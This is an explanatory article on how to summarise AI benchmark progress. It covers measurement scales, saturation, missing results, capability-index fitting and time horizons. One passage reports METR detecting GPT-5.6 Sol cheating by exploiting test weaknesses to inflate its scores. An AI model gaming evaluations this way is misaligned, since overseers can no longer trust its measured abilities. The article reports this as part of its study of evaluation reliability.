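# Summarising AI progress across domains: which performance trends can support comparisons with human abilities

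## What a summary of AI progress has to do

Summaries of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) reduce the results of many tests to a line on a chart, one number per model, or a comparison with a person, such as "PhD-level". The tests range from school arithmetic to commercial design work, most models have not been run on most of them, and the results often conflict.

Benchmark results in late 2026 vary widely between kinds of task. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra*. The same model succeeded on 20.8% of the paid freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, according to *Claude Fable 5.2*, a page from the rival developer Anthropic. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, succeeded on 41.3%.

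Astra's two scores average 59%, which describes neither its mathematics nor its freelance work. A sentence such as "Astra is very good" could mean that it beats other models, that it does what a trained person does, or that it has improved a lot in a year. Each of these claims needs different evidence. Distinguishing them requires a few terms, most of which come from educational testing and measurement theory.

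### Tests and scores

A **benchmark** is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, for comparing AI models. One example is GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. A **score** is the number the rule produces, usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right.

Scores depend on test conditions as well as on the model. The research organisation Epoch AI ran one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sixteen times on GPQA Diamond and got a mean of 55%, whereas Anthropic had reported 65%. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings and adds that testers often do not publish theirs. The amount of reasoning a model may do before it answers can matter even more. In Epoch AI's data on OTIS Mock AIME, a competition mathematics benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 36% in its ordinary mode and 78% with a large allowance for reasoning.

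A **frontier model** is one that was among the most capable when it was released. GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023. By July 2024, the much smaller GPT-4o mini had matched it in Epoch AI's estimates, but GPT-4 still belongs in any history of frontier models.

**Saturation** is the point at which the best models score so high on a benchmark that it no longer separates them. GPQA Diamond has reached this point, since the six recent models in OpenAI's comparison, from three companies, all score between 92.6% and 96.0%. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so a chart of any single benchmark can track progress only for a short period.

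Saturation at the frontier is an example of a **ceiling effect**, which occurs when a test is so easy for the models that take it that their scores bunch near the top and no longer show real differences between them. A **floor effect** occurs when a test is so hard that scores bunch near the bottom. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 showed both effects, scoring 92% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME. These scores show little more than that its mathematical ability lay somewhere between the levels of the two tests. Floor effects also keep appearing on new tests. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026. Astra scored 3% and the other four scored 0%, so the test cannot rank those four.

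A benchmark's floor can be above zero. Random guessing earns about 25% on GPQA Diamond, so a score of 27% may reflect almost no knowledge. A few older models scored only 13% to 15%, which Epoch AI traced to formatting. Answers that were not in the required form got no credit, even if they were correct.

A **human baseline** is the measured score or completion time of a stated group of people on the same tasks. The group must be stated because passers-by and specialists would set very different baselines. ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model into unfamiliar environments and counts the actions it needs, has a human baseline, and Astra used its actions more efficiently than that baseline on 96% of the levels. Other tests have a human *standard* instead, which is a judgement about what work is acceptable. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, judges of the freelance projects ask whether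 the work is what a client could expect from a commissioned professional. They can apply this standard without measuring how often real freelancers would meet it.

The last item is a piece of mathematics. The **logistic curve** is an S-shaped curve that turns the gap between ability and difficulty into an expected score between 0 and 1. Epoch AI uses it to calculate the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single number for each model that it estimates from results on many benchmarks:

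$$\text{performance}(m,b) = \sigma(\alpha_b\,[C_m - D_b]), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's **slope**, which sets how steeply the expected score rises as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty has an expected score of one half.

Suppose the slope is 1, and a series of models starts four units below a benchmark's difficulty and gains two units of capability every year. The expected scores in successive years are 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Capability rises at a constant pace, but the yearly gains in score are 10, 38, 38 and 10 points. Taken alone, the scores would suggest a slow start, a surge and a plateau.

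### Three kinds of scale

That example depends on which comparisons a scale supports. Race positions form an **ordinal scale**, which gives only the order, so the runner in second place may have lost by a hundredth of a second or by a minute. Degrees Celsius form an **interval scale**. The step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10, because zero is only the freezing point of water. Metres form a **ratio scale**, on which zero means no length, so four metres is twice as long as two.

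Benchmark percentages form a ratio scale when they count solved tasks, but not even an interval scale when they are used to measure ability. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 7% on OTIS Mock AIME and GPT-5, at its medium reasoning setting, scores 87%. On the easier tiers of FrontierMath, they score 1% and 25%. The gap between the same two models is therefore 80 points on one test and 24 on the other.

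The ECI is more like the Celsius scale. It is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 (medium) at 150, much as Celsius is set by the freezing and boiling points of water. Ratios of ECI values are therefore not meaningful, and these two values don't show that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Differences are easier to justify, because the formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty. But the formula assumes that equal differences mean equal amounts of capability, and a good fit to the benchmark scores does not by itself prove this.

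A similar point applies to time. Hours are a ratio scale, so a task that takes a person eight hours takes twice as long as one that takes four, but it is not necessarily twice as hard.

### Four claims that a summary can make

Someone who sums up the state of AI may be answering any of four questions:

1. Which of two models is better?
2. How good is a model compared with people?
3. How fast are models improving?
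4. Is the pace of improvement changing?

Roughly speaking, each asks more of the data than the one above it.

Ranking two models requires only an ordinal scale and a test that both have taken under similar conditions, but the order can change with the test or the scoring method. Astra beats Claude Fable 5.1 by about ten points on the top tier of FrontierMath and trails it by about eight on Humanity's Last Exam, a wide-ranging test of expert knowledge. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports the same pattern across groups of benchmarks. On versions of the ECI for single fields, Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Anthropic lists two kinds of result for its models on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, and they produce different rankings. Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 by 66.1% to 61.2%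 when marked against a checklist, but Opus 5.5 leads by 1800 to 1785 on Elo, a rating system used in chess that is based on the outcomes of games. A claim that one model is better therefore has to specify the ability being compared or give a defensible way of weighing different abilities against each other.

A comparison with people also needs a human baseline or standard, because a model's rank among other models doesn't show how it compares with people. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own daily work. None met the standard the organisation sets for its employees, not even the two models at the top of the ECI. Many benchmarks are little help with this comparison because, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch*, designers often calibrate a test's difficulty against what earlier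 AI could do, without reference to human performance.

Claims about the speed of progress need dates and a scale on which equal steps mean the same thing throughout. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that the best result on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5% when the index came out and 15.8% after a later round of tests. One can correctly call this a gain of 13 points, a sixfold increase, or a fall in the failure rate from 97.5% to 84.2%, but these descriptions leave very different impressions. Test conditions should also stay the same, but the Center gave the newer models stronger scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through many steps, so part of the gain may come from that software. Claims about how soon models will catch up with people need a human baseline, while claims about speed don't if they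 stay within the benchmark's own points.

Showing that the pace is changing requires comparing at least two rates, which takes results from at least three dates. It usually takes many more, because errors add up. Epoch AI's figure of 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a standard error of 3 points. If three scores at equally spaced dates each have an independent error of that size, the gain between two of them has an error of about 4 points, and the change from one gain to the next has an error of about 7. An apparent acceleration of 5 points could easily be noise. The choice of scale is a more serious problem, because more data will not fix it. Stretching one end of a scale doesn't change any rankings, but it can make steady progress look like a surge or a slowdown, as the logistic curve did with a constant gain of two units a year.

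### Comparisons with people

Few people outside the field want to hear about slopes and intervals, so summaries of AI progress usually compare the AI with a person. A **capability analogy** is an inference from "the AI matches this human on task X" to what the AI can do on task Y, or will do later. "Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath" only reports a result, but saying that Astra is as good as a research mathematician encourages listeners to assume it can do other things mathematicians do, such as choosing a problem worth working on or supervising a student.

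Some of these analogies name a **level**, usually a qualification or a job. The BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'* reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that using it felt like talking to "a PhD-level expert" on any topic. More specific levels are also common. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking Fable 5.2 to make a short film using only code, and he places the result at the level of a human expert. He also had it plan a business. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, wrote that the plan would have impressed him if a team of his MBA students had produced it at the end of a semester.

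Other analogies give a **duration**, such as saying that a model "does eight-hour tasks", meaning tasks that would take a skilled person eight hours. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as building financial reports "that could take a week of effort". Mollick had the model reconstruct a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, as a website with scholarly notes, and guessed that the job would have taken people months. These durations measure how long the work would take people. They are easy to confuse with how long the model keeps running, as when Anthropic writes that Fable 5.2 can run engineering projects for days. People who use a duration analogy generalise from the tasks somebody has tried to other tasks of the same length, and often from there to a person's whole working day.

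There is also the **growth story**, in which AI passes through the stages of a human education. At the same launch, Altman compared GPT-3 to a high school student, GPT-4 to a college student and GPT-5 to an expert. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that the models had gone from a smart high school student to a smart college student and were beginning to do doctoral and professional work. In programming, he said, they were already reaching beyond professional work. A listener who accepts the stages so far will expect the next one, at about the age when a person would reach it.

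## Which results exist, and how to choose a small set

These comparisons start from test scores, and most of the scores one would want do not exist. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public results for 188 models and 316 benchmarks. They found 4,493 of the 59,408 possible scores, or 7.6%. When they merged near-duplicates and kept only the 84 models and 133 benchmarks with the best coverage, the share rose to 23.3%.

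### Why the table is mostly empty

Many of the gaps come from timing. Most testers run a new benchmark on the models people are using at the time, and few go back to older ones. Epoch AI, for example, prioritises leading new releases. It has no results of its own for Google's PaLM, which it cannot run because Google only deployed the model internally. Testers also skip old tests when new models come out, since there is little to learn from giving a 2026 model a test that its predecessors almost solved.

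Other results are missing because testing is expensive or because testers reject a model's terms of use. Evaluating one model can cost thousands of dollars and take several days, according to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, so the most expensive tests cover few models. The ARC Prize Foundation, for example, declined to run its verified tests on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because users had to let Anthropic keep their prompts for 30 days, which would have exposed the foundation's private questions.

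Most existing scores are for popular models on popular benchmarks. A model's average across its available scores therefore depends partly on which benchmarks it was tested on.

The existing scores are also not all comparable. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that repeated runs with identical prompts can differ by 1 to 3 points, and that changing the software that administers a test can shift a score by more than 5. The treatment of refusals can matter far more. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 came with filters that blocked many questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Testers could pass the blocked questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, or count them as failures. The evaluator Vals AI did both. On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the first method and 55.56% with the second, which moved it from second place to 94th.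 The higher score is close to what a user of Anthropic's own apps would get, since those apps pass blocked questions on automatically, but neither score measures what Fable 5 could do without the filters.

### How good the available results are

Many popular benchmarks no longer separate the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks, most of which they found in developers' reports and highly cited papers. For each one they compared the gap between the best score, $s_1$, and the fifth-best, $s_5$, with the gap that chance could produce:

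$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

Here SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. The saturation index $S$ runs from 0 to 1, and a value near 1 means the top five models' scores are too close to tell apart. The index was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and at least 0.9 for 14 of those.

These counts depend heavily on how the method treats test length. Standard errors shrink as tests get longer, and a few of the benchmarks are enormous, so Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions with its square root to stop test length from dominating the results. Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 89%. Their method gives an index of 0.90, which they class as very high, whereas using the full 400 questions gives 0.12, which they class as low. When they used the full number on their own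 data, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class, but the order from most to least saturated changed little. There is therefore good evidence that some benchmarks are much more saturated than others, but weaker evidence that about half of them are saturated.

The index does not depend on how high the scores are, so it can also be high when models all score near the bottom (a floor effect). Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and the unsolved Erdős problems are an example.

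A benchmark's age and length were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, though this difference was not statistically significant. Longer tests were less saturated. Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions, too few to show that privacy doesn't help.

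A benchmark that separates models well may still not measure what its name suggests. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles gave evidence that the benchmark measured the ability it was meant to measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. A comparison with a human baseline appeared in 32.4%, so comparing AI with people on the other two thirds requires a baseline from elsewhere.

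Bean and colleagues cite AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problem writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward numbers. In their review, agreement between two reviewers coding the same article was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, many of which developers now use to compare frontier models.

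Academic studies of AI in fields such as medicine and law could fill some of the gaps, but they often test outdated models. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used a language model to sort through 112,303 papers and found 18,574 that evaluated language models. Where they could, they compared the most capable model in each paper with the best one available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points on the ECI, about half the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, and it was growing by about 4 points a year. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was still the most common main model in papers from the first quarter of 2026.

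The size of that gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave test dates. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.8 points, and assuming a full year lowers it to 3.8. The gap was above zero under every assumption. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable ECI score, the median gap was 3.5 points. Researchers who report their dates may be more careful in other ways, so this figure could understate the problem.

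Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. Doctors can then hear that "AI fails at diagnosis" when a study found only that GPT-4o mini is poor at diagnosis without tools. The audit did not repeat any of the studies with newer models, so it doesn't show how many of their conclusions would change.

### How scores become too high

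The best-known cause of inflated scores is **contamination**, which occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, end up in a model's training data. Researchers can detect it by testing models on new questions of the same kind. Bean and colleagues report that models did significantly worse on new problems resembling those in GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems, and conclude that contamination had probably occurred. Contamination can happen without any intent to cheat. Scores can also be inflated without it, because researchers who spend years trying to improve on one benchmark tend to keep the methods that suit it. These effects distort rankings and growth rates more when some models, especially newer ones, have benefited more than others.

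Selective reporting can mislead even when every number is correct. Anthropic published results on fourteen tests for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, a version with lighter safeguards. One of the two has the top score on thirteen, if the checklist score is used for AA-Briefcase. Three of the tests include no other company's model, and on a fourth, CyScenarioBench, each company's models faced different tasks. None is a dedicated mathematics benchmark, although GPT-6 Astra had set a record in mathematics. Anthropic may have had good reasons for choosing these tests, but any average of the table will reflect that choice.

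Models can also raise their scores by exploiting weaknesses in a test instead of doing the task as intended. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered this when it tried to measure the **time horizon** of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled human needs to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

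The time horizon was 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) under METR's usual rule, which counts attempts with detected cheating as failures. Counting those attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. Excluding them gave 71 hours, but with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because the exclusion removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Even the usual rule depends on how well METR detects cheating, since any cheating attempt it misses counts as a success.

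METR nevertheless concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That may be reasonable for judging the risks of a release. But analysts who use the trend to estimate a model's ability can't also use that estimate as evidence that the trend has continued.

### Choosing about ten tests

Researchers with hundreds of scores can combine incomplete results statistically. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this with a method similar to item response theory, which comes from educational testing. Someone with results from only about ten tests has to choose those tests well instead.

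Some evidence suggests that a small set can be enough. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that five benchmarks could predict the rest of a model's published scores with a median error of 3.93 points. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, studied eleven collections of scores and also found that results on a few well-chosen benchmarks largely determine the others. He recommends choosing the tests that best predict the rest. An error of 4 points is small when models differ widely, but frontier models often differ by less. Predictions from past patterns will also tend to miss a model's unusual strength or weakness at one kind of task.

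The following procedure is a synthesis of these findings and ordinary statistical caution. It is not an established method.

1. **Fix the domains first.** Decide which kinds of work the summary should cover before looking at any scores. Otherwise it is easy to choose the tests that support a conclusion one already likes.
2. **Take two tests of different difficulty in each domain.** If the models bunch together at the top or bottom of one test, the other may still separate them.
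3. **Require some models common to all the tests.** Without them, a difference between two averages may only reflect a difference between tests.
4. **Record the date, set-up and human baseline for each score.** The set-up includes who ran the test, how much reasoning the model could do, which tools it had, and how the testers counted refusals and cheating.
5. **Drop each test in turn.** Write down the conclusion, remove one test, and see whether it still holds. Then put that test back and remove the next.

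### A worked example

Suppose a reader wants to identify the best and second-best of four models from late 2026 at software, office work and science. These scores, in per cent, all come from Anthropic, including those for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

| Domain | Test | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | FrontierSWE v2 | 69.9 | 62.3 | 65.5 | 61.2 |
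| Software | FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1 | 45.5 | 42.8 | 41.1 |
| Office work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 (checklist) | 66.1 | 61.2 | 52.0 | 61.8 |
| Office work | AutomationBench | 51.4 | 42.5 | 41.4 | 53.9 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 74.6 | 58.7 | 68.1 | 64.8 |
| Science | Humanity's Last Exam (with tools) | 74.2 | 67.7 | 57.2 | no score |

Three models have taken all six tests. They average 66% and 46% on the two software tests and 60% and 45% on the two office tests, so the tests within each pair differ in difficulty. The two science tests are about equally difficult, with averages of 67% and 66%, but Terminal-Bench-Science tests whether a model can carry out an investigation, while Humanity's Last Exam tests knowledge.

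Most of the scores come from each model's highest reasoning setting, but Gemini's FrontierCode score comes from a medium setting, so it may be too low. Anthropic lists no human baseline for any of the six tests.

Gemini has no score for Humanity's Last Exam, which distorts its comparison with Opus 5.5. On the five tests that both models took, Gemini leads by 2.5 points. Their overall averages are almost equal, at 56.6% for Gemini over five tests and 56.3% for Opus 5.5 over six. This is because Opus 5.5's average includes Humanity's Last Exam, its best result.

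On those five tests, Fable 5.2 averages 62.2%, Gemini 56.6%, and Opus 5.5 and Astra 54.0% each. Dropping any one test leaves Fable 5.2 first, with a lead of at least 4.6 points. Gemini's second place depends on AutomationBench. Without that test, Gemini (57.2%), Astra (57.1%) and Opus 5.5 (56.9%) are effectively tied for second.

Measurement error is much larger than those differences. The software company Vellum gives a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points for each model in an earlier set of Terminal-Bench-Science results. If the errors are similar here, Fable 5.2's 6.5-point lead over Astra on that test is only a little more than one standard error of the difference between them. However, Fable 5.2 leads Astra on all six tests, which is stronger evidence that it is ahead than this one result.

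The table supports the claim that Fable 5.2 is best overall on these tests more strongly than the claim that it is best at office work. Its office-work average is about a point higher than Gemini's, but Gemini comes first without AA-Briefcase.

Dropping tests one at a time guards against a single unusual test, but it can't reveal a fault that all the tests share, and here every score comes from Anthropic, which makes Fable 5.2. If the reader had also put mathematics on the list at the start, Anthropic's table would have had no dedicated test for it. OpenAI's FrontierMath results, in which Astra beat the earlier Fable 5.1, would have helped fill that gap. It's unclear whether Fable 5.2 would still come first with mathematics included.

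The table also can't show how any of these models compare with people. To make that comparison, the reader could add the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety scores against a professional's work on the same projects. Anthropic gives no score for Gemini on this test, so adding it would allow the comparison for only the other three models and would not show which model is second.

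## Joining incomplete results into one capability scale

Averaging over shared tests doesn't work when two models have no test in common, as often happens with models released a few years apart. Examiners face the same problem when students sit different exams, and they solve it with **item response theory**, a statistical method that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind adapted the idea to AI models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and Epoch AI calculates the ECI in much the same way.

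### Comparing two models through a third

Suppose model P has taken only test X and scored 73%, while model Q has taken only test Y and scored 50%. P has the higher score, but Y may be the harder test. A third model, R, scored 82% on X and 38% on Y.

The logistic curve turns these percentages into distances. If both tests have a slope of 1, a score $s$ gives the gap between a model's capability $C$ and a test's difficulty $D$:

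$$C - D = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

A score of 50% means a gap of 0 between capability and difficulty, 73% means a gap of 1, 82% means about 1.5, and 38% means about −0.5. R scored 82% on X and 38% on Y, so its capability is about 1.5 units above the difficulty of X and about 0.5 units below the difficulty of Y. Y is therefore about 2 units harder than X.

Only the gaps matter, so we can set X's difficulty to 0, which makes Y's difficulty 2. P then has a capability of 1, R has 1.5 and Q has 2. P and Q are now on the same scale, although they have never taken the same test. The curve also gives estimates of the missing scores, about 88% for Q on X and about 27% for P on Y.

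Ranking the three models by average score would have put them in exactly the wrong order, with P first at 73%, R second at 60%, and Q last, at 50%, only because it took the harder test.

However, this comparison between P and Q depends entirely on R. Suppose R's training data had included some of Y's questions, and R had scored 62% on Y instead of 38%. Y would then seem only 1 unit harder than X, and Q's estimated capability would fall from 2 to 1, level with P's, though Q had not changed. With more linking models, a single misleading score distorts the estimates less. This is why Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

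### Fitting the curve to real scores

Real benchmarks have different slopes, so the fit needs the full formula behind the ECI, $\sigma(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b))$, in which each model's capability $C_m$ and each benchmark's difficulty $D_b$ and slope $\alpha_b$ are unknown. The slope reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If all the tasks are about equally hard, models go from failing most to passing most over a short range of capability, so the slope is steep. A mixture of easy and hard tasks produces a shallow slope.

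Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. So a model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. This makes ARC-AGI better at separating models near that difficulty, while WeirdML can track progress for longer.

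In the example with P, Q and R, one linking model was enough to find Y's difficulty because the slope was already known. Estimating the slope as well takes at least two linking models with different capabilities, and in practice many more, because scores are noisy.

Ho and colleagues estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once by **least squares**. They look for the values that minimise

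$$\sum_{(m,b)} \big[s_{mb} - \sigma(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b))\big]^2$$

where $s_{mb}$ is the actual score and the sum runs over every pair of model and benchmark that has one. They start with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, and a computer adjusts the values until the total stops falling. A small penalty on large values discourages extreme estimates. The whole calculation takes a few seconds.

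The method leaves missing scores out of the sum, so no one has to estimate them first. But it assumes that a model would have followed the same curve on the tests it didn't take.

The scores alone cannot fix the scale, because infinitely many sets of numbers fit them equally well. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the gaps between them, and so the predicted scores, unchanged. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore choose one benchmark, WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning about pronouns, and set its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. Setting the difficulty fixes the zero, as calling X's difficulty 0 did in the example. Setting the slope fixes the size of the unit, so that a model one unit above WinoGrande's difficulty has an expected score of 73% on it.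 The estimates changed very little when they used other benchmarks as the anchor.

### How well one curve fits

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible scores. From these, they estimated a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, a total of 253 numbers after excluding two values they had fixed. This is an average of about five scores per estimated number, but the scores are unevenly spread, and some benchmarks have very few.

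They measured the fit with $R^2$, the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for. It averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. These are good results for a method that describes each model with a single number, though the fit had already used the scores being predicted. Across all the data, the typical error was about 10 percentage points, so the method is much better at placing a model on a long scale than at predicting its score on a particular test.

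Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it did about as well as the logistic curve in cross-validation, which tests a fit on scores left out of it. The data therefore support a rise between a floor and a ceiling, but not the logistic curve in particular or the equal steps it assumes.

The resulting order of models mostly agrees with users' experience. For example, GPT-5 ranks above o3, and o3 above GPT-4o. But many people found the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 less impressive than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although it is larger on the fitted scale, at about 1 unit compared with 0.6. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have made the later step less noticeable. They also warn that their estimates for early models are especially unreliable because those models have few scores.

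The capability of frontier models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The calculation estimates capability without using release dates, so it does not force the trend to be steady or even upward.

Ho and colleagues checked whether the result depended on their choice of benchmarks by repeating the fit 100 times, each time dropping some benchmarks at random. The median rate was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the rates lay between 0.43 and 0.64. The choice of period mattered more. The main analysis uses data from 2023 onwards, and adding about 100 older scores lowered the rate to 0.42, with an interval of 0.37 to 0.46. The two intervals barely overlap, so anyone quoting the rate should also give the period.

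### Translating capability into time

A capability of 2.65 means nothing to most people. They can interpret it by comparing it with familiar models or by converting it into a time horizon, measured in minutes or hours of skilled human work.

Ho and colleagues took the models for which METR had published time horizons and fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon. They used about 60% of the models to find the line and the rest to test it. The $R^2$ was 0.85, and the line corresponds to this formula, with the time horizon $T$ in minutes:

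$$T = e^{\,3.69\,C_m - 4.58}$$

The table applies the formula to six models. Its time horizons are points on the fitted line, so they can differ from METR's measurements for individual models.

| Model | Estimated capability | Time horizon from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 8 minutes |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 23 minutes |
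| o1 (high) | 2.28 | 46 minutes |
| o3 (high) | 2.51 | 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 3 hours |

Newer models tend to be better at most things, so almost any two measures of capability will rise together. A fairer test of the combined scale is whether it predicts time horizons better than single benchmarks do. Ho and colleagues could make this comparison for 18 benchmarks, whose median $R^2$ was 0.62, with GPQA Diamond at 0.75. FrontierMath did better than the combined scale, at 0.97, but with only about ten models, and a high correlation is much easier to get with so few. SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software bugs, gave worse predictions than using no benchmark at all, even though METR's tasks also mostly involve software. The combined scale has an advantage here, partly because it covers more models than any one benchmark.

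Because the formula is exponential, time horizons have a constant doubling time when capability rises steadily. At 0.55 units a year, that doubling time is 4.1 months. The paper gives about 5 months in its main text and about 4 in a footnote. The interval for the growth rate alone gives a range of 3.4 to 5.0 months, before counting any uncertainty in the formula.

Small errors in capability also produce large errors in the formula's forecasts. Extending the trend gives a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028, which corresponds to some 1,900 hours of human work. A capability of 4.5 corresponds to about 2,800 hours, so an error of 0.1 units, or only about two months of progress, changes the forecast by almost half.

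When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol provides a rough check on whether this still holds. Lee gives it an ECI of 162, 12 points above GPT-5, which would mean 2.4 doublings from GPT-5's 3 hours, or about 16 hours. That is compatible with METR's estimate of 11.3 hours, but METR's interval, from 5 to 40 hours, is so wide that many other conversion rules would also have passed. The check may not be independent either, because Epoch AI has since added METR's time horizons to the benchmarks that make up the ECI.

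### Where the method goes wrong

Floor and ceiling effects carry over into the fit because the curve is nearly flat at both ends. With a slope of 1, raising a score from 50% to 51% takes 0.04 units of capability, while raising it from 1% to 2% takes 0.7 units, more than a year of progress at the frontier. Most models score near zero on a new and very hard benchmark, so its scores give little information about exactly how hard it is. Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. A chart that shows the hardest tests far above the best models may therefore exaggerate how long models will take to score well on them.

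Scores near the top of the curve cause the same problem for the strongest models. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a LessWrong post, uses a simplified version of the ECI to estimate how precisely one result can place a model. A score of 50% on the top tier of FrontierMath gives an ECI of 161.6 with an uncertainty of 0.75 points, while a score of 95% gives 176 with an uncertainty of 4. The post cautions against taking the particular curves too seriously, but any curve that levels off will lose precision there. Astra's score of 97.6% is even further along the flat part, so its ECI has to come mainly from harder tests.

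Specialised models cause a different problem, because no single position on the scale fits all their scores. In the data Epoch AI published when it launched the ECI, three models have almost the same index value, between 104 and 105.4. On the word problems of GSM8K, Falcon-40B scores 25%, Llama 2-13B scores 34% and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small model built for programming, scores 66%. Someone choosing between the three by index value could not have told that the Qwen model was the best at these problems.

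Frontier models are also specialised to some extent. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A specialised model's position on the scale depends on which tests it has taken. Its scores also help link the tests, so unusual scores can distort the benchmarks' estimated difficulties. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) allows for these differences by giving each model four numbers instead of one, but this requires more data for each model.

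Guessing and faulty questions bend the curve itself. With a slope of 1, the formula would place a model that scores 25% by guessing on a four-option test only 1.1 units below the test's difficulty, when the model could be any distance below. A test with wrong answers in its key has the opposite problem, since even a perfect model can't reach 100%. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* describes a correction for both. If guessing earns $g$ and the highest possible score is $u$, the corrected score is

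$$s' = \frac{s - g}{u - g}$$

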